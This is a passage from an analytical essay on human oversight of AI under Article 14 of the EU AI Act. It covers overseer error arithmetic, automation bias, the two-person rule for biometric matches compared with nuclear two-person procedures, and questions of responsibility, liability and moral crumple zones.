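The overseer increases the number of errors from 2 to about 4.3, because only 0.6 of their 3.54 overrides are right. They would still seem cautious to any observer, since they hardly ever intervene.

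The same overseer would improve a worse system:

| Errors of the system per 100 cases | Errors corrected | New errors by the overseer | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.94 | 4.34 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 6 | 2.4 | 16.4 |

The two effects balance at an error rate of about 9 per cent. Below that rate, the overseer makes results worse on average. For the system with a 2 per cent error rate, the overseer would have to override fewer than 0.6 per cent of correct outputs to improve results.

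Suppose a warning about automation bias makes the overseer twice as suspicious, so that they correct 60 per cent of the errors but override 6 per cent of the correct outputs. The final number of errors rises to 0.8 + 5.88 = 6.68. The warning has reduced automation bias but made the decisions worse. It would help only if it made the overseer better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, for instance by naming the kinds of diploma the program misreads.

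The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some may be much worse than others. If the program wrongly rejects someone, that person loses a chance of a job, whereas wrongly overriding a rejection may only lead the chain to hold an unnecessary interview. With the 2 per cent system, oversight is worthwhile if an error it corrects is at least 4.9 times as bad as an error it creates (2.94 / 0.6). For a ship's missile defence, a navy has to weigh the lives of an airliner's passengers against those of the ship's crew before it tells officers how readily to intervene.

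Article 14(4)(b) mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on a system's output, but not the danger that they will override correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as power doesn't shift to the machine, which could encourage providers to design for too much intervention. The extra mistakes would harm deployers and the people affected when an overseer reverses a correct decision.

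### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which research mostly contradicts. He argues that if people can't, the policies protect no one but still reassure the public. An agency can then buy an algorithm it could not otherwise have defended and point to the official who checks it. If something goes wrong, that official may get the blame. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote Green's charge that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They add that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green labels.

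Wilson and colleagues also cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining people and AI made results worse when the AI was better than the people, and improved them otherwise. This fits the arithmetic, in which the overseer improves only the weaker systems.

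Some oversight arrangements may do better than the average over many studies. The call workers in Pennsylvania did resist faulty scores, and in the experiments on friction, the same people checked better or worse depending on the design. A provider could run the kind of experiment that Langer and colleagues describe to measure what share of errors overseers correct and what share of correct outputs they override. It could then work out whether its oversight helps and change the interface if it does not. Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may over-rely on a system or lack time or knowledge, but still think the safeguard is preferable to none from a regulator's point of view. The arithmetic shows that oversight does not always improve accuracy, so a regulator who takes that view should ask for both figures.

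Green's own remedy is close to this reply. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. The main difference is that, without such evidence, Green would not let the agency proceed, whereas his critics would let it proceed and improve the oversight over time.

The AI Act falls between the two positions. It does not formally let a provider use human oversight to excuse a bad system, because its accuracy and data quality requirements apply separately. Providers must also test oversight, but only against their own thresholds, and Article 14 doesn't require them to publish how many errors overseers caught and how many they added. A buyer such as the supermarket chain could still ask for both numbers before signing the contract.

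## Verification by two people

The AI Act requires a check by a second person only for systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. The supermarket chain could have a second officer check every rejection, but it doesn't have to. Armed forces also use two-person rules, above all for nuclear weapons, so this requirement is the part of Article 14 that most resembles a military procedure.

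### What the two people have to do

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification systems, whether they search live or recorded footage. These systems compare one face with many in a database. The Act excludes one-to-one comparisons, which it calls biometric verification, such as a passport gate checking a traveller against their passport photograph (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

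Under the text published by the European Commission, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If cameras at a football ground flag a spectator as a man whom the club has banned, the stewards may not turn him away because of the alert until two people have each compared the pictures and concluded that he is the banned man. A second algorithm cannot replace the second person, because the text requires natural persons.

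This wording is firmer than the rest of Article 14 because paragraph 5 lacks the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" and requires the oversight measures to "ensure" that nobody acts without the two confirmations. In Baum and Laux's terms, the two checkers are in the loop, since nothing should happen if they don't respond. The provider can leave the procedure to the deployer or build it into the system, for instance by having the system withhold the message to the stewards until it has recorded both confirmations.

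Under the passage of the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people can come from one organisation or several, and one of them can be the person who operates the system. The club's camera operator could therefore be the first checker, and the second could be a colleague or someone from an outside security firm. Under the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically.

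The recital assumes that the two people verified separately, but a log only proves that both responded. The word "verified" must also mean something more than "confirmed", so each person should examine the pictures before agreeing. A deployer might still think two clicks are enough, with the second checker opening a screen already marked "confirmed" and pressing the same button. Neither the article nor the recital expressly forbids showing the second checker the first one's decision.

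The rule covers only positive identifications. If the cameras fail to recognise a banned man, no alert appears and nobody checks anything.

### The exception for police and border authorities

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reports that a later draft extended the exemption from this requirement, which it calls the "four-eye principle".

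A police chief cannot waive the second check, because only a law can provide for the exception. The Act does not define "disproportionate", so a parliament could exempt only emergencies or try to exempt every police search.

The exception could remove most lawful use from the two-person rule, because police and border authorities are the most likely users. EU data protection law makes it hard for companies to scan people's faces without their consent. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for scanning customers to find people whom courts had banned from its shops. Some private use is possible, and the Danish football club Brøndby obtained permission in 2019 to look for banned fans. If every member state used the exception in full, the two-person rule would no longer protect people whom the police might arrest because of a false match,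 though it would still cover private uses such as Brøndby's.

The recital's only justification for the exception is the "specificities" of these areas. The best practical arguments for it are probably staffing and speed. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, but that officer could send the pictures to a colleague elsewhere, since the recital allows the two people to come from different organisations. A wanted man may leave a railway station before two people have looked at his picture, but delay alone is a poor reason to exempt all searches, because both people can check at the same time. If each needs 30 seconds, a man walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 84 metres when they check one after the other and 42 metres when they check simultaneously, the same as with a single checker. The second checker's working time still costs money.

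Even where the exception applies, Articles 5 and 26 forbid the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. An arrest therefore needs some further basis, but a single officer may assess that basis.

### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with an American nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. They must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task.

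The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required units to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task. Both members of a team had to be trained in nuclear safety, assigned to the task and certified as personally reliable. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team. Anyone who noticed a wrong or unauthorised act had to stop it immediately. Teams could depart from the two-person rule if the weapon's safety rules allowed it or if an emergency immediately threatened people or the weapon, but exercises did not count as emergencies.

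Missile silos also enforce the rule physically. According to *Two-man rule*, from President and the Bomb, a launch requires two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both within a short time.

The rule can also catch honest mistakes, such as when a second technician notices that the first has connected the wrong cable. But most of its details make sense only if the main danger is deliberate wrongdoing. Under the Air Force's instruction, a violation occurred as soon as someone alone had the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people from any two-person team that could reach a weapon if they have access to secret information on how to bypass a weapon's safeguards. Their knowledge would help them spot technical errors, but it would also make sabotage easier.

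The same instruction makes the President the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. The two-person rule thus helps prevent a launch the President has not ordered, but it does not require a second person to agree that the order is right.

Recital 73 gives a different reason for Article 14(5), which is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences. Two honest, authorised checkers can still mistake one person for another. They should compare the faces separately, unlike members of a nuclear team, who work together because each has to see what the other is doing. The second check is most useful if the person making it doesn't know what the first person decided.

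### Four errors or twelve

Suppose a system raises 100 false alerts and each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of those they see. This rate is realistic, since *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average observer makes errors in 10 to 30 per cent of face-matching judgements, depending on the test. A single checker would let 20 false matches through. A second checker, working independently, would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of those, leaving 4.

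Errors are independent if the second checker is no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong. If the errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong about the same alert is

P = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each checker's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err on the same alerts. With an error rate of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both err is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The pair lets through 12 of every 100 false matches, three times as many as independent checkers would.

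| Correlation of errors | False matches that both confirm | First checker's 20 errors stopped by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The deployer pays for two checkers in every row, but in the last row the second checker adds nothing. A single expert who wrongly confirmed only 5 per cent of false alerts would do better than the pair in every row except the first. Article 14(5) requires competence as well as a second person, and the calculation shows why the deployer shouldn't treat the second person as a substitute for competence.

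The calculation also holds only if one refusal is final. The Act requires confirmation by "at least two" people but does not specify what happens if they disagree. If the club calls in a third person to settle each disagreement, two confirmations out of three might satisfy the literal wording. The two independent checkers disagree about 32 of the 100 false alerts, and the third would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of those, or about 6, raising the number of false alerts confirmed from 4 to about 10. A provider could prevent this by stating in the instructions that a refusal is final unless new information turns up.

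### What experiments with pairs have found

Two people monitoring the same machine do not necessarily make fewer errors than one. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had missed, and to follow its wrong instructions.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Of 144 students, 48 flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that their gauges and maps were always right, so they could have caught every error. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a second crew member made no significant difference.

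Teaching students about automation bias helped more than having them work with a second person. Students who received this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions was less effective, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect. A deployer who merely orders two people to verify each match may therefore achieve little.

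However, the experiment did not test separate verification. One student in each crew pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the screen and solved multiplication problems. Some people make less effort when they share a task, and neither crew member had to record their own decision.

Studies of face matching are closer to Article 14(5), and their results are more favourable to pairs. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students decide whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then in pairs that discussed the photographs and gave a joint answer. Pairs consistently did better than individuals. On a difficult test, they were right 86.7 per cent of the time, while the better member of each pair had scored 80.6 per cent alone. On an easier test, pairs did not do significantly better than their stronger member, which means that much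 of the advantage came from adopting that person's answers. Individuals did no better with an experimenter present, which suggests that pairs benefited from the discussion and not just from having company.

Discussing a match is different from verifying it separately, though, because a confident checker can persuade the other to accept a wrong match, and a joint answer leaves no second verdict to block it. A deployer could combine the two procedures by having each checker record a verdict alone and letting them discuss the case only if both confirm the match. Either checker could then withdraw their confirmation.

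Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, combined answers from people who never met. In their first experiment, 113 participants judged 80 pairs of faces on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". Individuals were right about 81.8 per cent of the pairs in the first round, and averaging two people's answers raised this to 84.9 per cent. Most of the gain was on pairs showing the same person. For pairs showing different people, which correspond to false alerts, accuracy rose only from 78.7 to 80.0 per cent.

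Averaging is more lenient than the Act. If one person is sure that two faces match and the other merely guesses that they don't, the average counts as a match, whereas under Article 14(5) the second person's doubt blocks it. The Act's rule would stop more false matches than averaging did, but it would also lose more true ones. Individuals in the first round wrongly rejected 15 per cent of the true matches. If two independent checkers each did so, 72 per cent of true matches (0.85 × 0.85) would survive, compared with 85 per cent for one checker. Losing a true match matters far more when the police are looking for an abducted child than when a club is looking for a banned fan.

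Carragher and Hancock report a correlation of about 0.54 between two people's answers. This figure should not be used in the formula above, because two people who judged every pair correctly would also give similar answers. The correlation of 0.5 in the example is therefore an assumption.

### How to keep the two checks independent

The first requirement is to hide the first checker's verdict until the second has recorded their own. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes earlier research in which people were more likely to accept a match if a human or computer partner had already called it one, even when the partner was wrong.

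The software's influence is harder to remove, because both checkers see an alert only after the software has found a match. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites studies in which people judged faces to be more alike after software had labelled them a match. A provider could hide the similarity score and show the spectator's picture beside six similar faces, without revealing which one the software had chosen. A checker who picked a different face, or none, would not have confirmed the match.

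Even these measures leave the faces themselves. The software selects the closest resemblance in a large database, so its false matches include people who look alike to anybody. Suppose 20 of the 100 false alerts involve near doubles, whom each checker wrongly confirms 80 per cent of the time, and the other 80 involve people whom each confirms 5 per cent of the time. Each checker makes 16 + 4 = 20 errors, as before. But if the two never communicate, both still confirm

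20 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 12.8 + 0.2 = 13

false matches. The correlation is about 0.56 although neither checker has influenced the other.

A well-known fingerprint error shows the same problem. In 2004 the FBI searched its database for a print that police had found after the Madrid train bombings. The candidates included Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Three FBI examiners declared a match, and an independent court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then traced the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the two prints were unusually similar and that the second examiner had known the first examiner's conclusion.

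Having more people check the same picture would not have solved this. The second checker needs other evidence, such as another photograph, the spectator's height or a document. Differences between the checkers can also help. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* cites findings from other fields that combining decisions worked best when group members used different strategies.

| What the two checkers share | How to reduce it | Does Article 14(5) require this? |
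|---|---|---|
| The first checker's verdict | Hide it until the second has decided | Probably, through the word "separately" |
| The software's verdict | Hide the score and mix in similar faces | Not expressly |
| The same misleading picture | Give the second checker other evidence | Not expressly |
| The same employer and manager | Take the second checker from another organisation | No, but the recital allows it |

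Carragher and Hancock note that professional experience does not guarantee that a checker will be exceptionally good at matching faces. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* tested whether screening tests could identify people who would do well at a realistic task. It found surprisingly modest gains from selecting people this way, and further gains from combining their answers. A deployer therefore has reason to test its checkers on pictures from its own cameras.

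### How strict the rule is, and where it came from

Article 14(5) is the Act's strictest rule on how people must oversee a system's individual outputs. It requires at least two people to judge each match before anyone acts on it. Article 5 goes further and forbids some uses outright. The exception to Article 14(5) weakens it considerably. The Act also sets no maximum error rate, so two tired people who make the same mistakes could satisfy the rule's wording while stopping very few false matches.

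The Act is still stricter on this point than the GGE's December 2025 text from the weapons talks, which has no measure requiring a second person to confirm a target before an attack.

There is no good evidence that the rule comes from military practice. The nuclear rules mainly guard against unauthorised acts by making people watch each other, while Article 14(5) requires separate judgements to guard against mistaken identity. Civilian precedents are closer. Companies often require two signatures on a large payment, and fingerprint laboratories have long had a second examiner verify a match. Like users of face recognition, the laboratories risk identifying the wrong person, so forensic practice is a more likely source than the nuclear rules, if the drafters borrowed the rule at all.

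## Responsibility for the outcome

Suppose two checkers confirm a false match and the stewards at a football ground turn away the wrong man. The AI Act requires the system's log to identify the two checkers, a requirement that applies to no other kind of high-risk system. Even in this case, the Act does not settle whether the checkers, the club or the software company should answer for the mistake. In the weapons debate, one of the main reasons for demanding human control is that somebody should be answerable for a wrongful death.

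### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have known that it might happen and could have influenced whether it did.
2. When a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control, nobody has both the knowledge and the influence.
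3. So if the weapon wrongly kills someone, it is unfair to blame anybody.
4. It is wrong to use a weapon if nobody could fairly take the blame for its wrongful killings.
5. So it is wrong to use a weapon without human control.

Imagine that a ship's missile defence shoots down an airliner because of a defect that no test had revealed. The engineers could not have foreseen the error, the captain reasonably relied on the tests, the officer on watch had no time to react, and punishing the computer would be pointless.

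People are often held liable for things they neither knew about nor influenced, but this does not refute the first premise, because liability differs from blame. A captain may lose command of a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that it took every care to avoid. Liability determines who pays or loses a post, whereas blame implies that the person acted wrongly. A court that convicted the captain of a war crime because of an undetectable defect would be punishing someone who had done nothing wrong. Liability can therefore compensate the victims' families without closing the gap in blame.

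The second premise leaves out the person who decided to use the weapon. Wood argues that limits set before deployment connect the weapon to a particular human decision and keep responsibility clear, even if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town, knowing that nobody can recall it, is reckless, because they understand the danger and could have chosen not to use it. Responsibility may therefore be clearest for the weapons that are hardest to control. The gap remains only where careful people relied on good tests and the weapon did something they had no reason to expect. Wood also assumes that states and companies act in good faith. That is reasonable for showing that control is possible, but rules on accountability also have to work when they act in bad faith or carelessly.

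The fourth premise is doubtful because war already involves deaths for which nobody is to blame. A shell with a hidden flaw may hit a house, yet few people conclude that armies must give up artillery. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy disciplined none of the crew, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. Still, an armed force has less reason to prevent errors if nobody is ever to blame for them, so it matters how often such deaths happen.

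The argument therefore gives armed forces a good reason to decide who will answer for a weapon before they use it, but it does not prove that every use of an uncontrolled weapon is wrong.

### What the weapons texts do about it

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out the excuse that the computer chose the target but doesn't identify who is responsible, so the text adds that states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated IHL, and for acting on the findings.

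The text lists understandable interfaces and training among the measures that promote responsibility. This reflects the first premise of the gap argument, since it is hard to blame an operator for misreading an interface that nobody could have understood.

These provisions seem to have survived in a weaker form. On 3 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said he had changed paragraphs 45 and 46 to reflect states' varying obligations. He had also cut paragraph 46 to its essence to avoid "interfering in internal matters". These were probably the paragraphs on suppressing violations and investigating incidents. The draft still included human responsibility and a human chain of command, which Armenia welcomed. The final report kept measures on responsibility.

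Investigators may still lack evidence, because the group dropped the requirement that weapons be traceable. If they cannot reconstruct why the ship's computer classified an airliner as a missile, they may be unable to tell whether the officer ignored a warning or never received one.

The chain of command matters in law because superiors can be held responsible for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, a doctrine called command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible if forces under their effective control commit crimes, they knew or should have known about the crimes, and they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I contains a similar rule. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it applies only when a subordinate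 has committed a crime, and a missile defence system cannot commit one. If the officer on watch made an innocent mistake, there is no crime for the captain to answer for. A prosecutor could charge the captain directly for deciding to use the system, but most war crimes require intent, so carelessness alone is usually a matter for military discipline or national law.

### The purpose of oversight in the AI Act

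Article 14(2) makes reducing risk the aim of human oversight and does not mention responsibility. Corrêa and colleagues find that writers often justify human oversight as a way to make somebody accountable, but that the Act does not focus on accountability or directly regulate liability.

Reducing risk and identifying who is responsible can require different arrangements. A display that helps personnel officers catch nine out of ten errors serves Article 14(2) even if nobody records who was on duty. A manager who signs every list unread lets the company attribute the decision to a named person but does not reduce risk.

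The Act's penalties fall on the organisations that have duties under it. Providers that breach Article 14 and deployers that breach their own duties for high-risk systems face the same maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. For a supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small companies, it is the lower of the two amounts, and each member state decides how far to fine its public authorities. A sole trader can be fined, but an employed personnel officer cannot, because the officer is neither a provider nor a deployer.

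The fines are also for breaches of duty rather than bad outcomes. An authority could fine the chain for appointing an incompetent overseer even if no applicant had yet been harmed, but it couldn't fine the chain for a discriminatory shortlist if every company involved had met its duties. The applicants don't receive the money from the fines.

The Act is better at preserving evidence. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and investigate them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory shortlist could count as one. But the investigation covers what went wrong with the system and how to correct it, whereas the weapons text also calls for identifying the person who should be held accountable.

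### Who pays for the harm

Liability law assigns some of the responsibility. Nannini and colleagues list the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply alongside the AI Act. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect, even if they were not at fault. If an AI system mismanages a ventilator and injures a patient, the patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. It may also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once Article 14 applies, a court might presume on this basis that a ventilator nobody can stop safely is defective.

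The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift the loss to an overseer. If a defect and a nurse's slow reaction both contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

The directive offers much less to a rejected job applicant. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but discrimination or lost income alone does not create a claim.

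National fault law is broader, but it usually requires the applicant to prove that somebody was careless and that this caused the loss. That is difficult when the evidence is inside a ranking program. Employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes, though the rules differ by country. A German employer, for instance, can avoid one form of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

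The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims for harm caused by AI systems easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

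Wilson and colleagues report criticism that the proposal protected commercial secrets better than claimants' rights, and that it excluded systems in which a human played a role. The exclusion gave companies an incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop. Its rationale was that a claimant can sue over the human decision in the ordinary way. But if a personnel officer approved a list in ten seconds, that review would have protected nobody, and it would still have denied the applicant the easier route to proof.

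### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had little control, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was closed and reduced the emergency cooling. Calling this operator error is accurate in a sense, but it draws attention away from the people who designed the panel.

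The legal scholar Melanie Fink has a related worry that under Article 14, overseers may absorb liability for failures they could not have prevented. Corrêa and colleagues call overseers the "last and weakest link" in the chain of oversight. Corrêa and colleagues also see an advantage in human oversight making it easier to assign liability to somebody, though that person could be the overseer, as Fink fears.

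Suppose 200 women and 200 equally qualified men apply to the supermarket chain. Its program shortlists 10 women and 30 men, and a recruiter approves the list.

In one version of the case, the recruiter sees only the 40 shortlisted applications, all of them good. The same list would have been proportionate if 100 women and 300 men had applied, because the program would then have selected 10 per cent of each group. The recruiter therefore cannot tell from the list whether the selection was proportionate. If the chain later disciplines the recruiter because "a human made the final decision", the recruiter is a moral crumple zone.

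In another version, the screen shows both selection rates with a warning. The recruiter has been trained to interpret it and has the time and authority to stop the process, but approves the list to finish before the weekend. It is fair to blame this recruiter, who is not a scapegoat merely for being the person nearest to the machine, though the software company and the chain may share the blame.

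Many real cases would be harder. If the screen lacked the figures but the recruiter could have asked for them, responsibility depends on whether a reasonably trained recruiter would have known to ask, and that depends on what the chain had taught its staff.

Fink's worry about compensation is less serious in hiring than it sounds. Under EU equality law, claims are mainly against the employer, and in *Dekker* (1990) the Court of Justice held that an employer can be liable for sex discrimination without being at fault. Once a woman presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In France, an employee who stays within the assigned task is generally not liable to outsiders, and in Germany an employee who was only slightly negligent does not have to reimburse the employer. The recruiter is therefore more likely to lose a promotion or the job than to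 pay damages. The worry is more serious for doctors, who have their own professional duties to patients.

### Protection for overseers, or an empty concept?

One view is that the AI Act is right not to make overseers personally responsible. A recruiter who oversees a hiring program doesn't choose it, write its manual or decide how many applications to review. The threat of penalties could also push the recruiter towards following the program, if they expect more trouble for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it.

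Experimental results are mixed on whether responsibility makes people more careful. Kupfer and colleagues found that reminding participants of their responsibility had no effect, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This may be because accountability helps when people expect to justify what they did and have the means to check it. The recruiter who sees only the 40 names lacks those means, so more accountability would cause worry without improving accuracy.

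The opposing view is that control is pointless if nobody has to answer for how they used it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Under the Act, the software company and the chain can both meet their duties, and the applicant may still find no such person.

The first view is right about overseers, but it doesn't justify leaving out everyone else. The Act's silence protects the recruiter only from fines under the Act, since the chain can still blame the recruiter internally. In a navy, the captain and the officer on watch both answer for the missile defence. The captain answers for switching it on near an air route, and more senior officers may answer for the training and the standing orders. The chain's equivalent of the captain is the manager who bought the program and decided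 how many minutes each application would get.

The Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring providers' quality management systems to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. It has no such rule for deployers in general. EU cybersecurity law already has a stronger rule. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires the management bodies of important organisations to approve and oversee security measures, and allows them to be held liable for breaches. A similar rule for high-risk AI could require each deployer to name a manager responsible for the decision to use the system and for the time and information that overseers receive. The recruiter would then be responsible only for what they could have seen and changed.
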